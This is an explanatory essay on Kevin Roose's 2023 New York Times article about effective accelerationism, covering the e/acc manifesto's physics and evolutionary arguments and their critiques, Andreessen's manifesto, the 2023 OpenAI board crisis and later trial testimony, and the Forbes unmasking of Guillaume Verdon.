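# Kevin Roose's 2023 New York Times article on effective accelerationism

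## What effective accelerationists argued, 2022 to autumn 2023

"This A.I. Subculture's Motto: Go, Go, Go", by the technology columnist Kevin Roose, appeared in the New York Times on 10 December 2023. It introduced general readers to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun on Twitter in 2022 that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible, without regulatory restraint. The article is still a reference point largely because it came out three weeks after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

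### A joke at the expense of effective altruism

The movement's name is a pun on effective altruism (EA). Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many work on malaria or factory farming, while others prioritize the risk that AI destroys humanity. Philosophers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. It partly overlaps with EA. Molly White points out in *Effective obfuscation*, a Citation Needed essay hostile to both EA and e/acc, that most people who care about responsible AI development are not effective altruists.

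For a long time this was a small world, and it stayed obscure until ChatGPT's success in late 2022. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) compares the support it had received from rich technologists to a financier's patronage of the arts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI".

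E/acc predates that letter by ten months. It grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, a voice-chat feature, early in the Covid pandemic. Most participants were pseudonymous, and many worked at large technology companies they found timid. One called himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon (Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was the physicist Guillaume Verdon). In May 2022 he and three others, known as Bayeslord, Zestular and Creatine Cycle, published a newsletter, and Jezos announced the movement in a tweet that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". The name replaces the "altruism" in "effective altruism" with "accelerationism", an existing body of theory about the speeding-up of capitalism and technology. Asparouhova calls the name a jab at EA.

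Jezos said on a Twitter Space in 2023 that he thought engineers at big companies had come to hate their own work, and he gave this as the motive for e/acc: "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Followers of e/acc also had names for their opponents. A "doomer" fears catastrophe from AI, and a "decel", short for decelerationist, wants to slow its development. Studio Dirt lists "safetycels" as well, for people who would put safety first. The first two are insults, often used against people who were keen on nearly every technology except AI.

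### From heat to capitalism

On 10 July 2022, Jezos and Bayeslord set out the theory behind the jokes in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points they said was "quickly put together". In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic reader called it the most interesting of the founding texts.

The list starts from Jeremy England, a physicist who studies matter that has energy constantly pushed through it. England builds on a relation that G. E. Crooks published in 1999. Take a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, and compare the probability of some change with the probability of the same change running backwards:

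P(forward) / P(backward) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy that the change releases into the surroundings. Entropy measures how far energy has spread into forms that can do no more work. If ΔS is 1 in natural units, the forward change is about 2.7 times as likely as the reverse. If ΔS is 10, it is about 22,000 times as likely. For example, billiard balls warm the cloth slightly as they roll to a stop, but nobody ever sees the cloth cool and set the balls rolling again.

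England's contribution was to ask which of two possible end states a driven system is more likely to reach. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates his answer into four terms. A state is more likely if the system dissipates a lot of work on the way to it, if the state is close to thermal equilibrium, if the path there can easily run backwards, and if the amount of dissipation varies little between paths. "Dissipative adaptation" refers to the effect of the dissipated work. Other things being equal, driven matter tends towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate the energy well. England has in mind things like a colony of algae in sunlight.

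Jezos and Bayeslord leave out the qualifier "other things being equal". According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and turns it into entropy. From this they argue that life copies itself because more copies use up free energy faster, which makes evolution a special case of the physics. In their account, intelligence has the same effect on a shorter timescale, since an organism that can spot patterns finds more resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, much as water freezes at a certain temperature.

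People then combine into "meta-organisms" such as companies and states. These compete, and a market sends resources to those useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is therefore "a form of intelligence", and the purpose of e/acc is to help it towards the "technocapital singularity". Technocapital is the British philosopher Nick Land's term for technology and markets seen as one self-driving process.

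The LessWrong contributor finds no error in England's derivation but very little support in it for the effective accelerationists' extension. England's result requires an outside source of work, such as the Sun provides for the Earth. The universe as a whole has no known outside source, so the result does not apply to it. High dissipation also does not distinguish living planets from dead ones, since Mercury is lifeless but absorbs and emits roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does. Life depends on chemistry, which enters the result through terms that nobody can calculate for a planet.

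England was also more careful than his admirers. A reader replying to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England warns that dissipation need not keep rising and that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards".

Maximising entropy would also mean putting matter into black holes, which advocates of that goal would not want. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than stars or living things. The LessWrong contributor imagines a civilisation that uses the entire energy output of the Milky Way. If it prevented two small black holes from merging just once, it would forestall more entropy than it could produce in three trillion years.

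### Regulation, variance and Fisher's theorem

The political half of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a case against top-down control, and much of it does not depend on the physics. Jezos and Bayeslord argue that regulators have only crude models of what their interventions will do, because society is a chaotic system that they observe only in part. Even perfect surveillance would not help, they say, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models a human can understand. They also consider hierarchies fragile, since corruption at the top spreads to everything beneath. Friedrich Hayek made similar arguments.

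They also argue that authorities suppress variance in a society to make it easier to run, and that a society with less variance adapts more slowly. In their view, over-regulating a new technology therefore slows the discovery of better ones. They contrast this position with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly any intellectual task.) In a footnote, they extend the argument to government and imagine an archipelago of small states competing for members and capital.

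They cite in support the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

Suppose a population has two equally common types. Members of one leave an average of 1.0 copies of themselves, and members of the other leave 1.2. Mean fitness is 1.1, and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 0.6/1.1 of the population, about 54.5 per cent, and mean fitness rises to about 1.109. The increase of about 0.009 is the variance divided by the mean, 0.01/1.1. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) gives this as the exact rule for a single generation.

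The variance can also change while the mean stays the same. If both types leave 1.1 copies, the mean doesn't rise. If they leave 0.9 and 1.3, the variance is 0.04 and the mean rises by about 0.036, four times as much. Selection also uses up variance, so once the fitter type has taken over, improvement stops until something new appears. It is therefore true that a system that improves by weeding out depends on variation.

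But "fitness" in this calculation means only the number of copies. The numbers would be the same if the two types were strains of a bacterium in a hospital ward, with the fitter one resistant to antibiotics. They would also be the same for two firms, where the faster-growing one may have the better product or may be dumping its waste in the river. The theorem predicts which type spreads, but it can't be used to judge whether that is good.

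Even within biology, the theorem is also too weak to support the manifesto's argument. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) splits the change in mean fitness into two parts. One is given by the variance, and the other comes from changes in the fitness values themselves, which can be negative, as when a growing population eats its food supply. The paper concludes that variance "may not cause 'progress'", though it does cause change. Fisher also seems to have rejected the popular reading. Jezos and Bayeslord cite him on mean fitness and its relationships, but *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) quotes him objecting that he had never written about that subject.

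Fisher's formula also has no term for an experiment that destroys the whole population, and this omission matters most for the argument over AI. Selection improves a population because the failures drop out and the rest survive. People in AI safety think advanced AI might be an experiment that leaves no survivors. Someone who believes that can accept everything the manifesto says about bureaucrats and variance and still want advanced AI slowed.

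### What the universe favours and what is right

Jezos and Bayeslord say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", which they believe favours ever larger and smarter civilisations. The main objection, which applies even if their physics is sound, is David Hume's argument that what ought to happen does not follow from facts about what happens alone. The LessWrong contributor observes that nature also tended towards infant death, and people did not feel bound to respect that tendency. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients must return to the ecosystem.

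Other people have drawn quite different moral rules from thermodynamics. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes the "thermodynamic imperative" that the chemist and Nobel laureate Wilhelm Ostwald proposed in 1912, which held that people should value free energy, waste none of it and put it to good use. Jezos used the same science to argue for expansion instead of thrift, but both men supplied these values themselves.

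The manifesto introduces a value partway through its argument. Near the top, it describes matter as capturing free energy and converting it "to more entropy". Later, when it discusses the will of the universe, it describes civilisations as converting free energy "to utility". Utility is a much more attractive thing to maximise, but England's equation does not include it.

Some e/acc supporters answered the objection on Twitter Spaces by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. The more careful form of this argument is that cultures compete, and that values favouring growth help the people who hold them to multiply while other values die out with their holders. In the long run, on this view, what people think right will converge on what spreads. The manifesto includes a version of this argument, claiming that an adaptive system will eventually outperform a static one.

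That may be true as a forecast, but it doesn't make the winning values correct. And if the process is inevitable, it doesn't need a movement to help it. As the LessWrong contributor puts it, someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if there is a choice about growth, the universe's preference can't be all that strong. Jezos and Bayeslord accuse their opponents of trying to decelerate the process, which means they think people can affect it. They could say that people can change only its speed and not its outcome, but they would still need a reason for wanting it faster that doesn't come from physics.

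### Would humans still be there?

Nothing in the argument so far guarantees humans a future, and the dispute with AI safety advocates turned bitter over this. Critics said Jezos would accept human extinction, and even think it good, if machines carried on civilisation. His defenders called this a smear and said he cares about consciousness and expects it to flourish.

Jezos and Bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...", and that parts of the movement, including Jezos, consider themselves "post-humanists". They argued that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" would have to move into non-biological carriers for civilisation to reach the stars, and that working on the technology for this is among the best things a person can do. They expected later generations to see attachment to the human form much as people now see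 the belief that the Sun circles the Earth. They added that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had been afraid of "evolutionary forks from itself".

None of this calls for anyone's death, and moving minds into machines could include the minds of living people. Only part of the movement is expressly post-humanist. But the manifesto expresses indifference to whether humans remain, since it nowhere makes their survival a condition of success. A parent species may or may not survive a fork, and the manifesto doesn't specify which to expect.

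Some of the founders' other statements were milder. Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that Jezos and Bayeslord repeatedly said they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, and that Bayeslord called such "reliability engineering" valuable work. They objected to using fear as the main guide. In a March 2023 Twitter Space, the musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, told them "You are freaking people out" and said the problem was their presentation.

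In one short line, Jezos and Bayeslord write that there is no need to worry about "zombies", systems that act intelligently but experience nothing, because conscious forms of intelligence will outcompete them. Much of their case depends on this claim, but they give no argument for it. If they are wrong, the competition they want to speed up could fill the universe with machines that feel nothing, which would be a disaster by their own standard. Plenty of effective altruists would also count a conscious machine's welfare equally with a person's. They disagree with Jezos mostly about the forecast, since they see no reason to trust that competition will produce such machines or that the people already here will survive it.

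### Andreessen, Tan and the debt to Nick Land

In 2023, wealthy and prominent people began to adopt the label. Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, both added "e/acc" to their public profiles. Adding the label is weak evidence that someone believes in dissipative adaptation. Asparouhova notes that many of the technologists who were drawn to e/acc did not work on AI, and she attributes its appeal to weariness with a decade of public criticism of their industry.

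Andreessen left a much fuller record of his views in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023. He declares a belief in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Several of his ideas closely match those in the July 2022 notes: the market is "a form of intelligence", central planners can never know enough, and variance is something to embrace. He leaves out the thermodynamics and argues from human benefit, saying that growth has lifted people out of poverty, that AI could cure diseases, and that any slowing of AI will therefore lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

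That last step assumes that faster AI saves more lives than it puts at risk. This is the point in dispute, and Andreessen does not argue for it. "Existential risk" comes first in his list of names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics", though he says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, whose headline uses "regulation" where he wrote "deceleration", placed him at the extreme end of the debate. He also insisted his philosophy was neither political nor utopian, and Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in the title of *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

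Effective accelerationists also disagreed with EA about charity. Mother Jones quotes Jezos as writing that "Giving money to charity is a waste", because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a company does. Andreessen argues that innovation in a market is already philanthropy, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the other 98 per cent goes to everyone else.

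Andreessen closes with a list of "patron saints" that includes Jezos, Bayeslord and Nick Land. Land was a central figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* warns that anyone trying to make up their mind about accelerationism should hurry, since the theory predicts that "you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently". Jezos and Bayeslord credit Land in a footnote with the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence, and Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him.

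According to Mother Jones, Land's work describes capitalism accelerating the world towards eventual destruction, which he welcomed, and he later turned against democracy and towards a form of eugenics that he called "hyper-racism". Jezos and Bayeslord kept his idea of a self-driving process but thought it would end well, though perhaps without people. Andreessen wanted a good outcome that included people, and wrote that the techno-capital machine "works for us".

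## The OpenAI board crisis and the unmasking of Beff Jezos

Until November 2023, effective accelerationism existed mostly on Twitter and in podcasts. Over the next five weeks, its supporters held a party in a San Francisco nightclub and treated the firing of Sam Altman as an attack by their enemies, and Forbes published their founder's legal name.

### The club night

On Monday 6 November, OpenAI held its first developer conference, in San Francisco. That night more than 300 people went to an "unofficial official" afterparty at the nightclub 1015 Folsom, where Grimes was the DJ and giant banners read "ACCELERATE OR DIE" and "COME AND TAKE IT". OpenAI did not sponsor the party. *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, a February 2024 feature by Dodds for The Independent, reports that one sponsor was Extropic, a start-up belonging to the man the guests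 knew as Beff Jezos.

Grimes was an odd choice of DJ. She had argued with Jezos and Bayeslord in March, and Stereogum's *Grimes DJs Event For Looser AI Regulations* (2023) notes that she also signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In front of a screen reading "Liberate AI", she told the crowd, "I disagree with the sentiment of this party," and said people needed to find ways to be safer about AI. Dodds reports that she wanted to play in "enemy territory" to encourage discussion. Few people seem to have come for the music. The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party but says she disagrees* (2023) repeats the San Francisco Standard's count of seven people dancing.

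### Altman's firing and return

Eleven days later, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They could do this because of OpenAI's unusual structure. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge, and the independent directors owned no shares. The directors' duty was to the mission, and they did not need investors' permission to act on it.

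On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. The board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, but gave no examples. The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also removed Greg Brockman, another founder, as chairman, and he then quit.

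The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She tried to bring Altman back, and on the Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign too unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed a letter telling the board to resign and bring Altman back. On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI decided to rehire him. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

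Effective accelerationists cheered this result, but the pressure for it came from OpenAI's staff and Microsoft. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that issued the extinction statement, told Dodds that competition between companies would shape AI and that "other ideologies, don't really matter that much".

### How e/acc supporters read the firing

Hardly anyone outside the boardroom knew why the directors had fired Altman, but e/acc supporters offered an explanation within hours. On Friday evening, an AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis called the firing "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon.

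On the Sunday, Fortune published some of that weekend's posts in an article by Lichtenberg (2023), *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Andreessen had reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, founder of General Fabrication, who told "doomer people" that they had taken their shot "with this ridiculous stunt" and that everyone was now ready to shun them. Jezos replied to Parlmer: "This was always their plan. Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He predicted that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again and advised other founders: "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined, anons."

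The venture capitalist David Sacks had a different complaint. He wanted Altman back, a board of founders and investors with "skin in the game", and the non-profit turned into an ordinary corporation. His argument was against letting people with no money at stake control a company, and it would apply whatever the directors' motives were. Jezos's complaint depended on those motives, because he claimed that effective altruists had got onto the board to take control of OpenAI and had now tried to do so.

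There were reasons to suspect something like this. Dodds writes that some of the directors had ties to EA. Altman was also a plausible target, since he had spent the year warning politicians that AI could be an existential danger while pushing OpenAI to sell more of it and publicly showing interest in Jezos's ideas. The first press reports also suggested that safety was an issue. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cited a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed source said that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, the speed of development and commercialisation.

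### Why the directors fired him

Shear was the first person in authority to contradict this account. He said he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced his post: "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. But Shear was trying to calm a company in revolt, and he soon demanded evidence from the directors himself, so his word alone is limited evidence.

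A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little role. The source said the directors mainly feared that Altman was gathering power inside the company and shielding himself from oversight, which threatened more conventional principles, such as making sure OpenAI's technology did not worsen injustice. The source was anonymous and probably sympathetic to the board, and by February 2024 the board's sympathizers had good reason to play down the doomer explanation.

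In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between them, and ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development and the company's finances as causes. In their view, the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal", and the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. They also found that the directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

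That last finding is hard to reconcile with a long-standing plan to take over OpenAI. But WilmerHale was working for a committee of the new board, which used the review to endorse Altman, and a finding that safety played no part in his firing suited the company well.

Much better evidence came in May 2026, when several of the people involved testified under oath in a federal court in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board in 2018, was suing the company, Altman and Brockman for abandoning its charitable purpose. His lawyers spent a lot of time on the 2023 firing because they wanted to show that Altman was dishonest.

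Toner testified by video that the process began when Sutskever came to her with concerns about Altman. She said there was no single cause. The directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" to refer to Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and said this behavior was hurting trust and productivity at the company. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He described a grievance about management, although a year is long enough to suggest planning. He quickly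 gave up and signed a letter supporting Altman's return because, he said, he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

Murati was in some ways the most useful witness, because she had opposed the firing. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI would fall apart. She nevertheless testified that Altman had created chaos and was at times deceptive. She said her concern was that he would tell one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Murati had since founded her own AI company, which gives her a commercial reason to think badly of OpenAI, but her account of Altman matches Sutskever's on the main points.

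One part of Murati's testimony does bear on safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati said Altman once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review, and that this was wrong. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board of directors "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with them. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony calls for more caution.

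Safety and candour were therefore not entirely separate matters. The board's job was to supervise a company trying to build AGI, which it could not do without accurate information. If Altman misled a senior colleague about a safety review, he was being dishonest about safety. E/acc supporters can fairly say that safety was part of the background to the firing, and OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review probably overstates how separate the two issues were.

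But this is very different from what Jezos alleged. A director with no worries about extinction could still object to a chief executive who skipped the company's own checks. Nothing in the reported testimony shows that the directors wanted to slow AI down, or that anyone had joined the board planning to fire Altman. They put Murati, who had led the development of ChatGPT, in charge of the company, which would have been a strange choice if they were trying to stop AI development. Musk accused Altman of putting profit before safety, so his lawyers would also have welcomed testimony that the board had fired Altman over safety, but Toner told them there was no single cause.

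Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the Board." He said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. He accepted that trust had broken down and that he and the board had "a big difference of opinion", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. He had earlier admitted to being "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with the directors.

On 18 May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours, finding only that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not decide whether Altman had been honest with his board in 2023, so the verdict doesn't vindicate either Altman or the directors who fired him.

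### Forbes names Verdon

Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon on Friday 1 December 2023, ten days after Altman's return and before any of this testimony was given. Verdon is a Canadian physicist who studied at McGill University and the University of Waterloo. He then worked on quantum computing at Google, where he contributed to TensorFlow Quantum, a tool for machine learning on quantum computers. In 2022 he helped found e/acc and co-founded Extropic with Trevor McCourt.

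Extropic, which was designing AI chips based on thermodynamic principles, announced in December 2023 that it had raised $14.1 million. Verdon's work there drew on much the same physics as his movement's theory of the universe. According to Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, few people knew before the Forbes article that the founder of Extropic, which was still operating in secret, ran the Jezos account.

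Verdon had spoken on podcasts as Jezos, so the reporters had recordings of Jezos's voice. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared Jezos's voice with Verdon's and found a match. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Forbes had identified Verdon through voice recognition. However, the comparison required a sample of a known person's voice, so the reporters may already have had Verdon's name and used the analysis to check it.

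The next day Pirate Wires (2023), a technology publication friendly to e/acc, accused the Forbes reporter, Emily Baker-White, of doxing Verdon by publishing his legal name against his wishes. Its writer had seen some of Baker-White's emails and reported that she and her editors had decided the disclosure was in the "public interest". The writer thought this absurd, since Verdon had only an early-stage start-up and about 50,000 followers, and suspected that Forbes's real targets were his more powerful admirers, Andreessen and Tan. People disagreed over whether "dox" was the right word, but Pirate Wires considered that a distraction from the moral question of when a journalist may take away someone's anonymity. The piece also described EA in passing as "the philosophical agent" of OpenAI's near-collapse. Two weeks after the firing, at least one sympathetic writer was treating the e/acc explanation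 of it as established.

Alexander objected too, although he admires the principles of EA and disagrees with Jezos about AI. Journalists had once exposed his identity, and their defenders said he had invited it by using his real name elsewhere. He thought that excuse could not apply to Jezos, whose voice reporters had analysed. He blocked Baker-White on X (formerly Twitter) and promised never to give Forbes an interview. He also said that he often complained about accelerationists failing to answer their critics, but that they were still doing better than the media.

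The best argument for publication concerns Verdon's business more than his name. He was telling a large audience, including investors, that slowing AI would be a disaster, while he owned part of Extropic, which stood to gain if AI grew quickly and had helped pay for the club night. Readers could judge his arguments on their merits without knowing this, but they could not allow for his financial interest. Forbes could have reported only that Jezos ran an AI hardware start-up, but in such a small industry that description could easily have led people to Verdon anyway.

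Verdon did not try to recover his anonymity. On 8 December he gave his account of the unmasking on the Upstream podcast, in the episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). The other guests included Bayeslord.

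## How the article presented the movement and its quarrel

This account of the article relies on other people's descriptions of it. The fullest is Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023), a blog post published the same day as the article. According to the post, Roose defined e/acc as the belief that AI and other emerging technologies should advance at full speed, with "no guardrails or gatekeepers", and named Andreessen and Tan among its supporters. The blogger names Bayeslord and Based Beff Jezos as the writers of the movement's newsletter and notes that Forbes had identified Jezos as Verdon. The blogger still found it "a bit unclear" who led e/acc, and thought its fervour recalled the cyber-utopians of the early Web.

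Later writers have cited the article as a source on e/acc's famous endorsers, the influence of Nick Land and his Warwick group on the movement, and a warning about it from Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary.

Roose's definition covers the politics of the 2022 manifesto but leaves out the physics, probably rightly, because supporters disagreed about the physics. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, told Dodds that e/acc meant realising that people who build AI serve the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, said that for him it was about solving problems "here and now", so a definition based on the physics would have excluded him. Roose's phrase "no guardrails" is a little too strong for the founders, who said they valued work on making AI reliable and objected mainly to guardrails imposed from above.

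### Who had already written about e/acc

Other journalists had explained the movement before Roose. Business Insider did so in July 2023, after "e/acc" began to appear in investors' Twitter profiles. In October The Information, a subscription news site about the technology industry, ran a feature by Margaux MacColl headlined "It's a Cult". The Irish Times (2023), a national newspaper with a less specialised readership, covered the "latest obscure philosophy" and Andreessen's and Tan's support for it on 7 September. Its columnist doubted that a billionaire's utopia would suit a worker who had lost a job to AI.

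In Citation Needed, Molly White dates the phrase's entry into the mainstream to the OpenAI board crisis, when Altman was fired and then returned. She doesn't mention Roose.

So the claim that the article introduced e/acc to the mainstream is too strong, but earlier coverage was thin. Four days after the article came out, the philosopher Émile Torres wrote in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that, with a few exceptions, the popular media had published very little about accelerationists. The New York Times has far more general readers than any of the publications above, but without readership figures for the article, nobody can say how many of them learned about e/acc from it.

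The article was also better timed. In July, e/acc was an unusual label that some rich men put in their social media profiles. By 10 December, its supporters had spent three weeks claiming that effective altruists had tried to take over OpenAI, the best-known AI company in the world. The movement's founder had also been publicly identified and had a start-up.

Raimondo, a member of the US cabinet, had also rebuked the movement. She spoke on 2 December at the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California, mainly about chips. Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reported that she wanted more money to enforce the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. But she also criticised a view in Silicon Valley that she described as "move fast and break things" and "effective acceleration". She said, "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous."

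Raimondo's remark shows that officials had noticed e/acc eight days before Roose wrote about it, but not that they had studied it. She got the name slightly wrong and treated the movement as a new version of Facebook's old motto.

Dylan Dean, a software engineer, replied to Raimondo's remarks in The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*. Dean argued that if AI is so dangerous, the United States has more reason to stay ahead of China, and if it isn't, there is no reason to slow down. The argument works if the danger is what China would do with AI, but not if the danger is that nobody can control the technology, because then developing it first doesn't help. Raimondo could also have answered that export controls were her way of staying ahead.

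### What the press thought the quarrel was about

The Free Press drew the sharpest contrast between the two camps. In a 19 December feature, Julia Steinberg called the fight for OpenAI "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future". Effective altruists wanted regulators to manage a threat to humankind, while e/acc supporters trusted the market. Altman did not call himself e/acc, but Steinberg called him the movement's "poster boy" and concluded that his return had put its supporters in control.

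She based this partly on an unnamed source who said that almost all of the 770 employees who had threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". That is hard to believe, because employees could want Altman back as chief executive without holding any theory about markets and intelligence. Even Sutskever, who had helped to fire him, signed a letter supporting his return.

Steinberg's own interviews suggest a less tidy dispute. Augustus Doricko, who was 23 and ran the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker, saw e/acc as a revolt against his generation's despair, including about the climate. Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, said the "first physical manifestation" of e/acc was GrowSF, a non-profit that campaigns for more housing and better-funded police in San Francisco. Antonio García Martínez, a technology founder and author, complained that the largest companies supported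 AI rules to keep start-ups out. Only the last of these views is about AI, and someone who doesn't fear extinction from AI could share it.

Steinberg also wrote that effective altruists dominated policy discussions in Washington, citing President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and Raimondo's speech as evidence. But a commerce secretary can object to breaking things without being an effective altruist, and a story with only two camps puts everyone who urges caution in the same one.

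Asparouhova's explanation in The New Atlantis, that technologists had tired of public criticism of their industry, fits better with what Steinberg's interviewees said. In her account, they were also quarrelling with colleagues who had come to agree with the critics. She did not find an ordinary political divide either, as e/acc supporters split roughly evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll.

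White criticised both philosophies. She argued that each lets its followers justify nearly anything they already wanted to do, and that each assumes AGI is close. In her view, that assumption suits people who profit from AI because it draws attention away from harms AI is doing now, such as biased algorithms, hidden low-paid labour and the loss of artists' rights. She pointed to the £15 million manor in Oxford that prominent effective altruists bought for conferences, and to Andreessen's three mansions in Malibu. She also warned that there were "far more than two sides to this story".

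White's argument about motives explains one camp better than the other. Investors in AI companies gain if nobody regulates those companies. It is harder to see what effective altruists gain by asking a booming industry to slow down, and White concedes that some of them give away much of their income and live modestly. Knowing either camp's motives also doesn't tell us whether AI is dangerous.

Prospect, a British magazine, took both sides to be sincere. It described doomers who feared that AI would eliminate humanity and accelerationists who thought they owed it to future generations to develop it quickly, and it suggested that both were too confident about the distant future. The writer preferred to discuss the data used to train the models. In April 2023 the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI had examined text from 15 million websites that companies used to train language models.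 Google's patent database, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers were among the largest sources, so the models learned mostly from the rich world, especially America and Britain.

### Where the two sides did disagree

There is still a good case for describing the quarrel as e/acc against EA, and Torres, who dislikes both, sets out much of that case. The two sides estimated the danger very differently. Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", while many effective altruists thought it high enough to make the risk the most important problem in the world.

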